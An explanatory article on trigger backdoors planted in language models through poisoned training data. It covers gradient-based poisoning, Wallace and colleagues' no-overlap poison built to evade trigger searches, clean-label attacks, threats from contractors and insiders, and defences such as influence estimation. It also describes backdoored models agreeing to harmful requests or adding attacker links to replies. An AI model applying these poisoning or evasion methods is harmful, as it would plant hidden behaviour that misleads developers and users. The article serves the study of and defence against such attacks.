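# Trigger backdoors planted through training data in language models, and the insiders who could plant them

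## How training data can plant a hidden trigger in a language model

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a phrase, a sentence pattern or some wider context. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by adding or altering some of the training examples, without editing the model's code or its internal numbers.

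Many people produce or handle those examples. Strangers write the web pages that developers collect, companies sell text and code, contractors write sample answers and rate the model's replies, and the developer's own staff sort, store and load all of it. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the data or the training systems. An insider with a grudge, or one secretly working for somebody else, could in principle plant a trigger, as researchers have done many times in experiments. Insiders have interfered with AI systems before, but there are few or no public cases of one planting a trigger through training data.

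### How a text model learns from examples

The learning is easiest to see in a sentiment classifier, a program that reads a film review and labels it positive or negative. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook on language models, builds one using logistic regression. In the simplest version, each word has a numerical weight. To judge a review, the classifier multiplies each word's weight by the number of times the word occurs, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5, and anything above that counts as positive.

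Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start at zero, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them. For each review it compares the correct label y (1 for positive, 0 for negative) with the predicted probability p, and changes each word's weight as follows:

change in weight = η × (y − p) × x

Here x is the number of times the word occurs in that review, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. (The gradient proper is (p − y) × x. It points in the direction in which the error grows, so the step goes the opposite way and the sign flips.)

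Jurafsky and Martin work through one such step with two features, the counts of positive and negative words in a review. The review is positive and contains three positive words and two negative ones. With all weights at zero, the prediction is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the label of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for positive words rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, and the weight for negative words rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.10. The second change is in the wrong direction, since negative words should not count in a film's favour, and it happened only because this satisfied reviewer used some. Later, unhappy reviews full of negative words will push that weight below zero. A classifier becomes accurate largely because other examples correct accidents like this.

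A generative language model produces text instead of a label, but it learns in much the same way. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In the book's illustration, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the model picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again. In training, it predicts the next word of a real document, and the training procedure then adjusts its weights to make the right word more likely. Predicting the next word is still classification, with one label for every word in the vocabulary.

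A poisoned language model can go wrong in many more ways than a poisoned sentiment classifier, which can only return the wrong label from a short list. The language model might write gibberish, suggest insecure code, or comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Because each word it produces becomes part of the context for the next, a trigger near the start can steer everything that follows.

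### Terms and measurements

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples, called poison examples, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes backdoor poisoning, which works on any input that contains the trigger, from poisoning that degrades the model's overall performance and poisoning that changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. It calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and some researchers call backdoors "trojans". Overall degradation usually shows up in the developer's standard performance figures, but a backdoor may not if its trigger is rare in normal use.

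Researchers therefore report at least two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, measured it on a sentiment classifier by replacing the main noun phrase in 100 negative sentences with the trigger and counting how many the classifier then labeled positive. They ran the same test on an unpoisoned classifier to see how many of these errors would occur without the attack.

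Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves correctly on inputs without the trigger. In the same experiments, accuracy on the regular validation set fell by at most a tenth of a percentage point, from 94.8% to 94.7%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

For generated text, the definitions stay the same, but "correct" has to be defined. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate was the share of outputs with the trigger that switched language, and clean accuracy was the share of outputs without it that did not. They also tested strings that resembled the trigger. If a model switches language for those too, its backdoor is imprecise, and its developer is more likely to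 find it by accident.

The poisoning rate is the share of all training data that is poisoned. Wallace and colleagues' training set held 67,439 examples, so 50 poison examples make a rate of about 0.07%. In a set ten times larger, the same 50 examples would make a rate of about 0.007%. The difference between rate and absolute number matters in practice because Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poison documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

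All of this happens before or during training. Other attacks leave the model unchanged and manipulate what it reads afterwards. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in text that the finished model will process, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the model's restrictions. The effect of these attacks ends when the manipulated text is removed, whereas a backdoor is stored in the weights and is present in every copy of the model. The same web page can be a prompt injection if a finished model fetches it while answering a question, or poisoning if a developer collects it for the next training run.

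After training, someone still has to supply the trigger for a backdoor to work. For classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. That requirement seems too strict for text. One of Wallace and colleagues' triggers was the title of a James Bond film, which innocent reviewers will type without the attacker's help.

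### Ten reviews and one rare word

Suppose a word-count classifier has already trained on thousands of genuine film reviews, and its weights for common words have settled. An attacker now adds ten reviews. Each complains about a film in ordinary terms, contains the word "halberd" once, and is labeled "positive". None of the genuine reviews contains that word, so its weight is still zero.

Over one pass through the whole training set, the change in the weight for "halberd" is the sum of the changes from every review:

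total change = η × Σ (y − p) × x

Genuine reviews have x = 0, so their terms are 0, whatever their labels and however many there are. Each of the ten poison reviews has x = 1 and y = 1, so together they change the weight by η times the sum of their (1 − p) terms. A predicted probability is always below 1, so all ten terms are positive and the weight can only rise.

Suppose the weights of the other words in each poison review add up to −2, which is a clear complaint and gives a predicted probability of 0.12. Suppose also that those weights stay fixed and the learning rate is 0.1. Each of the ten predictions falls short of the label by 0.88, so the first pass raises the weight for "halberd" from 0 to 0.88. The prediction is now 0.25, and the second pass raises the weight to 1.63. The third raises it to 2.22, which makes −2 + 2.22 greater than zero, so the classifier classifies all ten complaints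 as positive. The weight keeps rising after that, but more slowly as the predictions approach 1.

Now someone writes a new negative review that mentions a halberd. If its other words add up to −1.5, the extra 2.22 flips it to positive. If they add up to −4, the review stays negative, at least until further training raises the weight. The attack success rate therefore depends on how negative the inputs are and how long training has run. In a review without the word, the new weight is multiplied by zero and the score doesn't change, so the attack preserves clean accuracy.

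A common word such as "boring" would make a much worse trigger. The ten poison reviews would push its weight up, but hundreds of genuine negative reviews also contain it. Each of those contributes a negative term, (0 − p), and together they would outweigh the attacker's ten. Genuine reviews don't contain the rare word, so adding a million more of them to the training set would add only zeros to the sum for its weight.

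The sum simplifies real training, in which the other weights also change. Many procedures average over a batch of examples instead of summing, which makes the steps smaller without changing their direction. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which would eventually stop the weight from growing.

More importantly, this intuition proves nothing about large neural networks. Logistic regression has one weight per word, and its error surface has a single lowest point, which gradient descent moves towards from any starting point. Jurafsky and Martin point out that networks with several layers offer no such guarantee. A network also turns words into lists of numbers and passes them through weights that all words share, so clean text that never mentions the trigger can still change the weights the backdoor depends on, and may gradually erase it.

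Sharing can also help the attacker, because a poison review that lacks "halberd" can still affect how a neural network treats that word. In the word-count classifier, such a review cannot move the word's weight. Wallace and colleagues got poisoning to work both with examples that contain the trigger phrase, which they call "with-overlap", and with examples that share no token with it, which they call "no-overlap".

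### Who can change the data, and where

Developers train a large language model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text, most of it from the public web. Post-training follows, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three parts: instruction tuning on written instructions with responses, preference alignment on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Data reaches these stages by several routes, and different people can alter it along the way.

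| Step | What happens | Who can change the data |
|---|---|---|
| Web collection | Developers gather web pages, public code and reference works | Anyone who can publish or edit online; staff who choose the sources |
| Purchase | Vendors deliver text, code or labelled examples | The vendor's staff and subcontractors |
| Contractor-written examples | People write instructions and good answers to them | The writers, their supervisors, and staff who merge the work |
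| Preference ratings | Raters pick the better of two answers | The raters; users whose feedback enters training |
| Filtering | Programs remove duplicates, junk and toxic text | Engineers who write, update or run the filters |
| Storage | Finished datasets sit on servers until training | Anyone with permission to overwrite the files |
| Training | Engineers mix the datasets and start the run | Engineers who set the mixture or load the data |

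An outsider has no legitimate access and can only leave material where a developer may pick it up. There are many such places, because open language models train mainly on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of web snapshots, each with billions of pages. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. However, Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering, enters the training set or has the intended effect.

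Contractors who write or rate examples have legitimate access to training data but may see little of the rest of the pipeline. Their work, however, goes into datasets much smaller than the web crawl and into the stages that shape how the model answers requests. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply such data, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. Models now also write some training data, so a compromised model could pass its faults on to a successor.

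Most post-training data comes from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning it generally takes an insider. They make an exception for products that learn from user feedback, where outsiders could give bad answers a thumbs-up. They also think companies probably vet private data less strictly than web data, because companies expect attackers on the public internet and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. They offer no measurements to support this.

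Employees with access include researchers, engineers and interns who work on the datasets, filters, storage or training runs. Unlike outsiders, they may be able to see how the filters work, and those who maintain a filter could weaken it without writing any poison examples. Some employees could also replace a model's weights with those of a separately poisoned copy. This might produce the same backdoor, but it is model tampering rather than data poisoning.

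Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often use their authority to override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They would usually still need somebody to do the technical work. Junior researchers and engineers, by contrast, handle training data and weights directly, and their actions attract far less notice inside the company than an executive's.

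## Experiments that planted fixed triggers in text classifiers

Researchers test backdoors by playing both attacker and victim. They poison a public dataset, train a model on it and count how often the trigger works. The basic experiment has changed little since 2017. For a film-review classifier, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a rare word, and a target label, such as "positive".
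2. Take some negative reviews from the training set and insert the trigger into each.
3. Change the labels of those reviews to "positive" and mix them with the untouched reviews.
4. Train the classifier in the ordinary way.
5. Insert the trigger into negative reviews that the classifier has never seen, and measure the attack success rate on them.
6. Measure clean accuracy on ordinary test reviews, and compare it with that of a classifier trained without poison.

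Step 5 leaves out positive reviews because the classifier should call those positive anyway.

### From stop signs to film reviews

The early experiments used images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to recognise American road signs. They added poison examples to the training data: pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The network then misread 90.3% of stop signs that had the square, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network read it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They assumed the attacker was an outside firm that trains the model for a customer, so it could change the training settings as well as the data.

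Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave their attacker much less power. The attacker could only add pictures to a face-recognition dataset and knew nothing about the model or the other pictures. With a hard-to-notice visual pattern as the trigger, about 50 poison pictures among some 600,000 (about 0.008%) gave a success rate above 90%. Chen and colleagues inferred from the small number of pictures that compromising one member of a data-collection team would be enough, but they did not test this on a real team.

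Attacks on text followed two years later. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) attacked an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. They trained it on 10,000 film reviews. They inserted the trigger, a bland sentence about having watched a 3D movie, at random points in negative reviews relabeled "positive".

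With 50 poison examples, the attack succeeded 58% of the time for a five-word version of the sentence and 78% for a fifteen-word version. With 100, the longer version reached 95.5%, and with 200 every version passed 96%. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for the unpoisoned model. Dai and Chen don't report how often the unpoisoned model called the same test reviews positive. Since it got about 15% of ordinary reviews wrong, some of the counted successes were probably ordinary mistakes, which matters for the 58% figure but hardly affects the 95.5% figure. Dai and Chen, too, named malicious insiders as people who could carry out the attack.

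### Words, sentences, structures and styles

An inserted sentence is easy to see once someone looks for it, so researchers tried triggers that add nothing to the text. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of trigger on BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, further trained to classify sentences from film reviews. The rare-word trigger was a meaningless pair of letters such as "cf", and the sentence trigger was a short remark about watching the movie. For the structure trigger, a paraphrasing program rewrote each text to open with a subordinate clause, so that "The ending disappointed me" might become "When the ending came, it disappointed me".

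A fourth kind of trigger is writing style. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, used another program to rewrite reviews in the style of the Bible. The table compares all four triggers on BERT and the same film-review dataset, with the style row taken from this second study.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy of unpoisoned model | Inspectors' score |
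|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 90.9% | 92.2% | 72.5 |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 86.8 |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 90.9% | 92.2% | 9.9 |
| Writing style | 92.2% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 15.1 |

The style figures are for attacks that only poisoned the training data. When the researchers also changed the training procedure so that the model had to learn to tell poisoned examples from normal ones, the success rate rose to 94.7%.

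The last column measures how well people could spot the altered text. In both studies, inspectors read 40 poisoned and 160 normal sentences and judged whether a human had written each one or a machine had altered it. Their F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of poisoned sentences they caught with the share of the sentences they flagged that were poisoned. Someone who flagged one sentence in five at random would score about 20, and the inspectors scored lower than that on structure and style triggers. The scores are rough, since inspectors scored 72.5 on rare words in one study and 85.4 in the other, but that difference is small compared with the gap between inserted and rewritten triggers. Filters that delete out-of-place words are also much less effective against rewritten triggers.

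Abstract triggers are also harder for a model to learn. The structure trigger succeeded 93.1% of the time on an LSTM and 98.2% on BERT. In a separate test, a small classifier recognised the altered structure 96.6% of the time from BERT's internal representations and 78.4% of the time from the LSTM's. Qi and colleagues suggest that more powerful models might therefore be more vulnerable, because they pick up subtler features, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a trend.

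Rarity helps here too, as it did for "halberd". When Qi and colleagues tried six sentence structures as triggers, the most common, which already made up 32% of the training sentences, succeeded 88.9% of the time and cut clean accuracy to 86.6%. The rarest, at 0.01%, succeeded 96.9% of the time, and clean accuracy was 90.4%. Writing styles followed a similar pattern. The Bible style was the easiest for the model to distinguish from ordinary reviews. The tweet style was the hardest, and it worked as a trigger only 72.3% of the time.

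Style attacks are hard to measure because a program that rewrites a complaint in biblical language may soften or lose the complaint, and then "positive" may no longer be the wrong answer. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises this possibility, and a separate attack in *Mind the Style of Text!* hints at it. That attack rewrote reviews in various styles until an unpoisoned classifier got a rewrite wrong. Annotators found that only 49.5% of a sample of 200 such rewrites kept their original sentiment. The attack selects for rewrites that changed the meaning, so the share among ordinary test reviews is presumably much higher. Still, some of the 92.2% may be cases where the classifier correctly read a review whose meaning had changed.

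### Wrong labels and right labels

A complaint labeled "positive" is dirty-label poison, meaning that anyone who reads both the text and the label can see that they don't match. The inspectors in the two studies judged only whether a sentence looked machine-altered, so their low scores are weak evidence that they would have missed a mislabeled complaint.

Clean-label poison removes that clue. The attacker puts the trigger into a favourable review and correctly labels it "positive", so a reviewer who checks examples one at a time finds nothing wrong. The only sign is that the trigger keeps appearing with the same label. To notice this, the reviewer must compare many examples and already suspect the right word, structure or style. A contractor who writes training examples could produce clean-label poison that looks like ordinary good work.

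The drawback for the attacker is that each example has less effect, because the ordinary words already predict the label. In the word-count classifier, the prediction for each mislabeled complaint was at first off by 0.88. For a favourable review whose other words add up to +2, it is off by only 0.12, so the first update to the weight for "halberd" is about a seventh as large.

Neural networks are more complicated, but Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, likewise note that clean-label attacks often need higher poisoning rates than dirty-label ones. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) used language models to write clean-label poison in a chosen style. It also describes a trade-off between strength and stealth, in which a very distinctive style may make a stronger trigger but makes the poisoned examples easier to spot as outliers. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible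 Poison* (2025) continues this work with subtler features of style.

### Poisoning the weights instead

An attacker can reach the same result without touching the victim's data. Many developers download a pretrained model and train it further on their own examples. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in the pretrained model and used two methods to help it survive the victim's training. They penalised changes that this training would tend to undo, and they replaced the model's internal representation of the trigger word with the average representation of ten words typical of the target label, such as "great". Because the victim's data rarely contains the trigger, later training barely changes that representation. On film reviews, the trigger flipped every negative example, while accuracy on text without the trigger was 92.3%,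 compared with 92.9% for a clean model. On spam, it flipped fewer than 60% of messages. A higher learning rate in the victim's training cut the flip rate on film reviews to 65%.

### Later tests on larger models

The experiments of 2017 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. The text models were tiny by current standards and only assigned labels, and the datasets were public and mostly small. The researchers also had advantages that an insider might lack. For the structure trigger, Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set (about 1,400 sentences). They chose that rate by checking its effect on a validation set, but a contractor who never sees the finished model would have to guess the rate. In all these tests, the researchers also placed the trigger in the input themselves, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

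Some experiments with larger models have been no more realistic than those with smaller ones. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026), Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi tested a removal method on models they had poisoned with rare-word, inserted-phrase and sentence-structure triggers. Besides BERT, they used LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2 models with about 7 billion parameters, some sixty times as many as BERT. But they still trained them as classifiers on public datasets of 8,000 examples or fewer, and relabeled 10% of the examples outside the target class.

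Tan and colleagues used far less poison. They assumed an attacker, such as a contractor or annotator, who can add training examples but cannot touch the training process. They trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Each poison example paired a harmful request ending in a single trigger word with a one-word agreement and no harmful text. Beyond about 50 poison examples, the models agreed to almost every request with the trigger, largely regardless of dataset size. Fifty examples are 0.5% of the largest dataset, a fortieth of the poisoning rate in *Hidden Killer*. The Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 mostly agreed and stopped. All of these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

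Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, worked on how the trigger would reach the model. They imagine a company whose AI assistant reads incoming emails and support tickets. The attacker sends a ticket written partly in biblical style, and the assistant adds a link of the attacker's choosing to its summary or draft reply. In tests on tasks that the attacker had not known about when planting the backdoor, the Bible-style trigger worked at least 97% of the time on every model, with false alarms on at most 2.5% of ordinary inputs. (A separate result of 90% on GPT-4 came from hidden instructions in the prompt, without any poisoned training.)

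However, the attacker in this scenario supplies the model and can change the training objective as well as the data. Changing the objective raised the success rate of style triggers by around 30% on average, and by 83% for a Shakespearean trigger on LLaMA-3.1. An insider who could only add examples to the dataset would probably get a much less reliable backdoor from the same styles.

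## Wallace and colleagues' poison examples that never mention the trigger

Someone who knows the trigger of an ordinary backdoor can easily find the poison by searching the training data for the trigger, and can then delete the suspicious examples. In 2020, Wallace and colleagues designed poison examples to evade this search. The examples share no token with the trigger, yet a model trained on them still learns to react to it. They developed the method from an earlier attack that did not change the training data.

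### Nonsense phrases that work on any review

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of words that push a trained model towards one chosen answer, whatever text the attacker adds them to. For film reviews, they began with "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of positive reviews. They used the model's gradients to find replacement words that would make the answer "negative" more likely, swapped those in, and repeated the process on more batches.

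The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the start of positive reviews cut an LSTM classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. (The 2020 paper mistakenly describes this trigger as turning negative reviews positive.) Accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

Some triggers made more sense. In another task, the model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the second sentence made one model answer "contradiction" for 99.4% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow. On such pairs, the same word cut accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% in a model that had not been used in the search. Wallace and colleagues found that these triggers matched known biases in the training data, so the models had, in effect, learned them by accident.

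An attacker using this method has to get the phrase into every input, and gibberish stands out. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple heuristics can detect such phrases. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presented triggers that read naturally, but the attacker still had to use whatever phrase the search found.

### Triggers that ordinary users type

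The 2020 attack reverses the order. The attacker first picks a phrase and then poisons the training data so that the phrase becomes a universal trigger. If the phrase is "Apple iPhone", customers will type it in their own tweets, so the attacker does not have to alter any. A company that uses the poisoned classifier to analyse those tweets would wrongly conclude that nearly everybody loves the phone.

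Choosing the trigger phrase also avoids a problem with fixed triggers, which work best when they are rare in the training data but are then also rare in normal use. One chosen phrase was "James Bond: No Time to Die". The film came out in 2021 and the review dataset dates from 2013, so no genuine training example contained the full title, but people reviewing the film later would use it often.

The simple way to plant such a trigger is to write complaints about the James Bond film and label them "positive". Wallace and colleagues used this method, called with-overlap poison, as their upper bound. The no-overlap version, which never mentions the trigger, takes some mathematics to construct.

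### How to write poison without the trigger

Call the clean training data C and the poison examples P. Let A be a set of sentences that contain the trigger. For the James Bond attack, A was 50 negative sentences about the film, which the researchers wrote by hand. The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights. The training loss measures how badly a model with those weights predicts its training labels, and the attack loss measures how far it is from calling the sentences in A "positive". The attacker's problem is then:

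choose P to minimise attack loss(A; θ*)

where θ* = the θ that minimises training loss(C ∪ P; θ)

The second line is the victim's training run on the clean and poison data together (∪ means "combined with"). The first line is the attacker's assessment of the finished model. Because that assessment depends on the training run, an exact solution would require training a model to the end for every possible wording of the poison, which is infeasible.

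Wallace and colleagues replaced the whole training run with a single step of gradient descent:

θ′ = θ − η × ∇training loss(C ∪ P; θ)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇ (the gradient) lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The attacker uses the weights after one step, θ′, to approximate the final weights θ*. Because the poison affects that step, its wording changes the attack loss at θ′, and the attacker can calculate which changes in wording would lower that loss. The researchers call the result a second-order gradient because it is the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient.

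It is easier to see why this works from an approximation that holds when the step is small:

attack loss(A; θ′) ≈ attack loss(A; θ) − η × (a · g)

Here a is the gradient of the attack loss, and g is the gradient of the training loss. The dot between them is a dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The attack loss falls fastest when the two gradients point the same way, so a good poison example moves the weights in the same direction as openly mislabeled James Bond complaints would. The formula doesn't require the poison example to share any words with those complaints, because a neural network uses nearly all the same weights for every word.

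The attacker now has a direction for improving the text, but cannot follow it smoothly, because there is nothing halfway between two words. The solution comes from the 2019 attack. A network represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i in the poison example, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and hᵢ the gradient of the attack loss with respect to eᵢ. Replacing the token changes the attack loss by about (e′ − eᵢ) · hᵢ. The old token is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the comparison, and the attacker looks for

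the e′ in V that minimises e′ · hᵢ

where V is the set of embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and hᵢ were (2, −1). A candidate at (1, 1) would score 2 − 1 = 1, and a candidate at (−1, 2) would score −2 − 2 = −4, so the second one looks better. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

The score is reliable only for changes smaller than swapping a word. Wallace and colleagues therefore calculated the attack loss for each of the 50 best-scoring candidates at each position and kept the one with the lowest loss.

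Developers shuffle their data and train on small batches, so the attacker can't know which other examples will share a batch with a poison example. To account for this, Wallace and colleagues placed the poison example in many random batches and averaged the gradients. The attacker also doesn't know the victim's weights, so the researchers averaged over an ensemble as well: several unpoisoned models trained with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training) and stopped at different points.

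Each poison example starts as a different sentence from A, with the trigger in it and the wrong label attached. To meet the no-overlap rule, the search keeps replacing tokens until it has replaced every token of the trigger phrase. Starting from different sentences makes the set of poison examples more effective and harder to remove completely.

### Results on three tasks

Wallace and colleagues tested both kinds of poison on a sentiment classifier, a text generator and a translation model. The last column gives the poisoning rate for the no-overlap result.

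| Task | Training data | With-overlap poison | No-overlap poison | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints with the James Bond title become "positive" | 67,439 examples | 100% success with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples | 0.07% |
| "Apple iPhone" sets off negative text | About 50,000 comments | Negative text appears only from 50 examples | Nearly 20% with 150 examples | 0.3% |
| German for "iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" | 160,239 sentence pairs | 100% with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with up to 150 examples | 0.09% |

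The classifier was RoBERTa Base, a pretrained model with 125 million parameters that the researchers trained further on film reviews. The other two triggers were "Empirical Methods in NLP" and "this talentless actor". With-overlap poison had a 100% success rate for all three triggers, while the success rate of no-overlap poison varied by phrase. Each test set had only 100 sentences, so the 49% could be off by about ten percentage points either way by chance. The poison barely changed clean accuracy.

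The 0.07% poisoning rate for this experiment makes the attack look a little more impressive than it is, because most of the 67,439 examples are fragments of the same sentences, each with its own label. Without the fragments, the poisoned training set has 6,970 examples, and the 50 poison examples make up 0.72% of it, about ten times the original rate.

For text generation, the researchers took a model pretrained on Wikipedia articles and trained it further on Reddit comments. They then prompted it with "Apple iPhone" 100 times and judged by hand whether each continuation was negative. Generated text was harder to control than a label, even when the poison contained the trigger. The no-overlap examples printed in the paper are complaints about phones with other product names, so the poison may have made the model more negative about phones in general. That would still count as a success in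 this test, since every prompt was "Apple iPhone".

Wallace and colleagues meant translation to be the hardest case, because a German word has few correct English translations and the clean data keeps repeating them. They tried to make the model translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" and, in another test, "beef burger" as "fish burger". For the coffee test, they relaxed the no-overlap rule so that "coffee" could appear in the poison examples, but "iced" and "hot" could not. They repeated the same 50 poison examples to reach 150. They trained the model from scratch and tested it on 36 sentences, counting only exact matches for the wrong phrase.

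### Three defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to stop training early. In Wallace and colleagues' James Bond attack using with-overlap poison, the attack's success rate rose slowly during training, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly and then levelled off. A developer who stops sooner loses some accuracy but gets a weaker backdoor. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success rate, and so can't tell when to stop.

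Another option is to look for odd text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a passage, and it tends to be high for garbled sentences. The researchers ranked the 6,970 examples by perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model, and inspected them from the highest down. After 622 examples, about 9% of the total, they had found 18 of the 50 poison examples. Checking 622 at random would have found four or five, but someone using the ranking still has to read about 35 examples for each poison example caught. Many genuine examples also ranked high, since film reviewers write strange sentences too.

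If the developer already knows the trigger, the model's representations are more useful. The researchers measured the distance between each training example's sentence embedding and that of the nearest misclassified sentence containing the trigger. The closest 1,555 examples, 22% of the dataset, included 42 of the 50 poison examples, whereas a random sample of that size would have included about 11. Someone could read that many film reviews in a few days, but reading 22% of a web crawl would be infeasible.

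The embeddings suggest that similarity to sentences with the trigger is only part of the reason the poison examples work. Some of the poison examples did lie close to the trigger sentences after poisoning, but before poisoning many of them were farther away than ordinary training examples were.

### How well concealed the poison is

No-overlap poison evades one check, a search for the trigger phrase. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that search, so with-overlap poison escapes it too. The extra concealment helps the attacker only after the developer has noticed the backdoor and worked out the trigger. In the James Bond experiment, the attack succeeded about half as often with no-overlap poison as with with-overlap poison.

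The poison is also not very well hidden from human readers. The sentiment examples printed in the paper are partly incoherent, and they keep pieces of the original complaint despite being labeled "positive". An annotator who checked text and label together would probably question them. The phone complaints read much more naturally and have no separate label to contradict.

Wallace and colleagues tested their poison on models that had the same architecture as the models used to write it, but different random seeds. For sentiment, both also started from the same public RoBERTa weights. The researchers argue that an attacker can often guess the architecture, but they acknowledge that the attack requires some knowledge of the victim's dataset and model. An engineer on the project would have all of that knowledge, while an outsider might not. The researchers tried only a handful of phrases because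 each one required training dozens of models, but they say they did not cherry-pick them.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tested the concealment more stringently by estimating how much each training example had contributed to a suspicious prediction. The standard method is to save copies of the model during training and, for each copy, take the dot product of the gradients for the training example and the prediction. The attacker increases essentially the same quantity when writing the poison, so effective poison should stand out whatever words it contains. Existing estimates tended to overlook examples that the model had already learned to predict confidently, so Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled the gradients to correct for this.

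They tested this on a variant of the attack in which 50 poison examples flip the label of one particular short review instead of every review with a trigger phrase. Before they applied their method, the attack worked 97.9% of the time. The method removed between 99.6% and 99.9% of the poison and only 0.02% to 0.03% of the clean data, or roughly 13 to 20 of 67,349 examples. (Wallace and colleagues give the size of the clean dataset as 67,439, apparently because two digits were swapped in one of the papers. The poisoning rate is 0.07% either way.) After retraining, accuracy was slightly higher than before.

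This is far better than reading 1,555 examples to find 42. However, the defender needs the training data, saved copies of the model and at least one affected input among those they examine. If the attack uses a trigger phrase, someone would first have to give the model a sentence containing it. The method can also miss attacks that use very few poison examples, or so many that they no longer look unusual. An attacker could try to write poison with less conspicuous gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that this only slightly weakened their defence, but they tested this on images.

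Calculating gradients for every training example once took too much compute to be practical for large models. According to *Small edits, large models* (2026), newer tools have made this kind of tracing feasible for models with billions of parameters. The paper's example is a campaign in which a small group of volunteers made 125 Wikipedia edits that measurably changed how language models answered on the edited topics.

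### Indirect poisoning of pretraining data

Poisoning experiments on larger models often went back to examples that contain the trigger, as Wan and colleagues did in 2023 when they carried the James Bond trigger over to instruction-tuned models. Other researchers still left something out of the poison. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues hid part of the target instead of the trigger. They poisoned a code-suggestion model with 350 million parameters so that it would suggest insecure code, but left a telltale part of that code out of the poison. The model suggested the complete insecure code at least once in ten tries for 20.4% of relevant prompts, compared with 41.9% when the poison showed all of it, so concealment again cut the success rate by about half.

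In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining, with both the trigger and the response missing from the data. Their purpose was benign, to let the owner of a dataset find out whether a company has trained a model on it. The owner adds poison that teaches any model trained on the dataset a secret response to a secret prompt. The prompt was up to 256 random tokens, and the response was one to ten random tokens.

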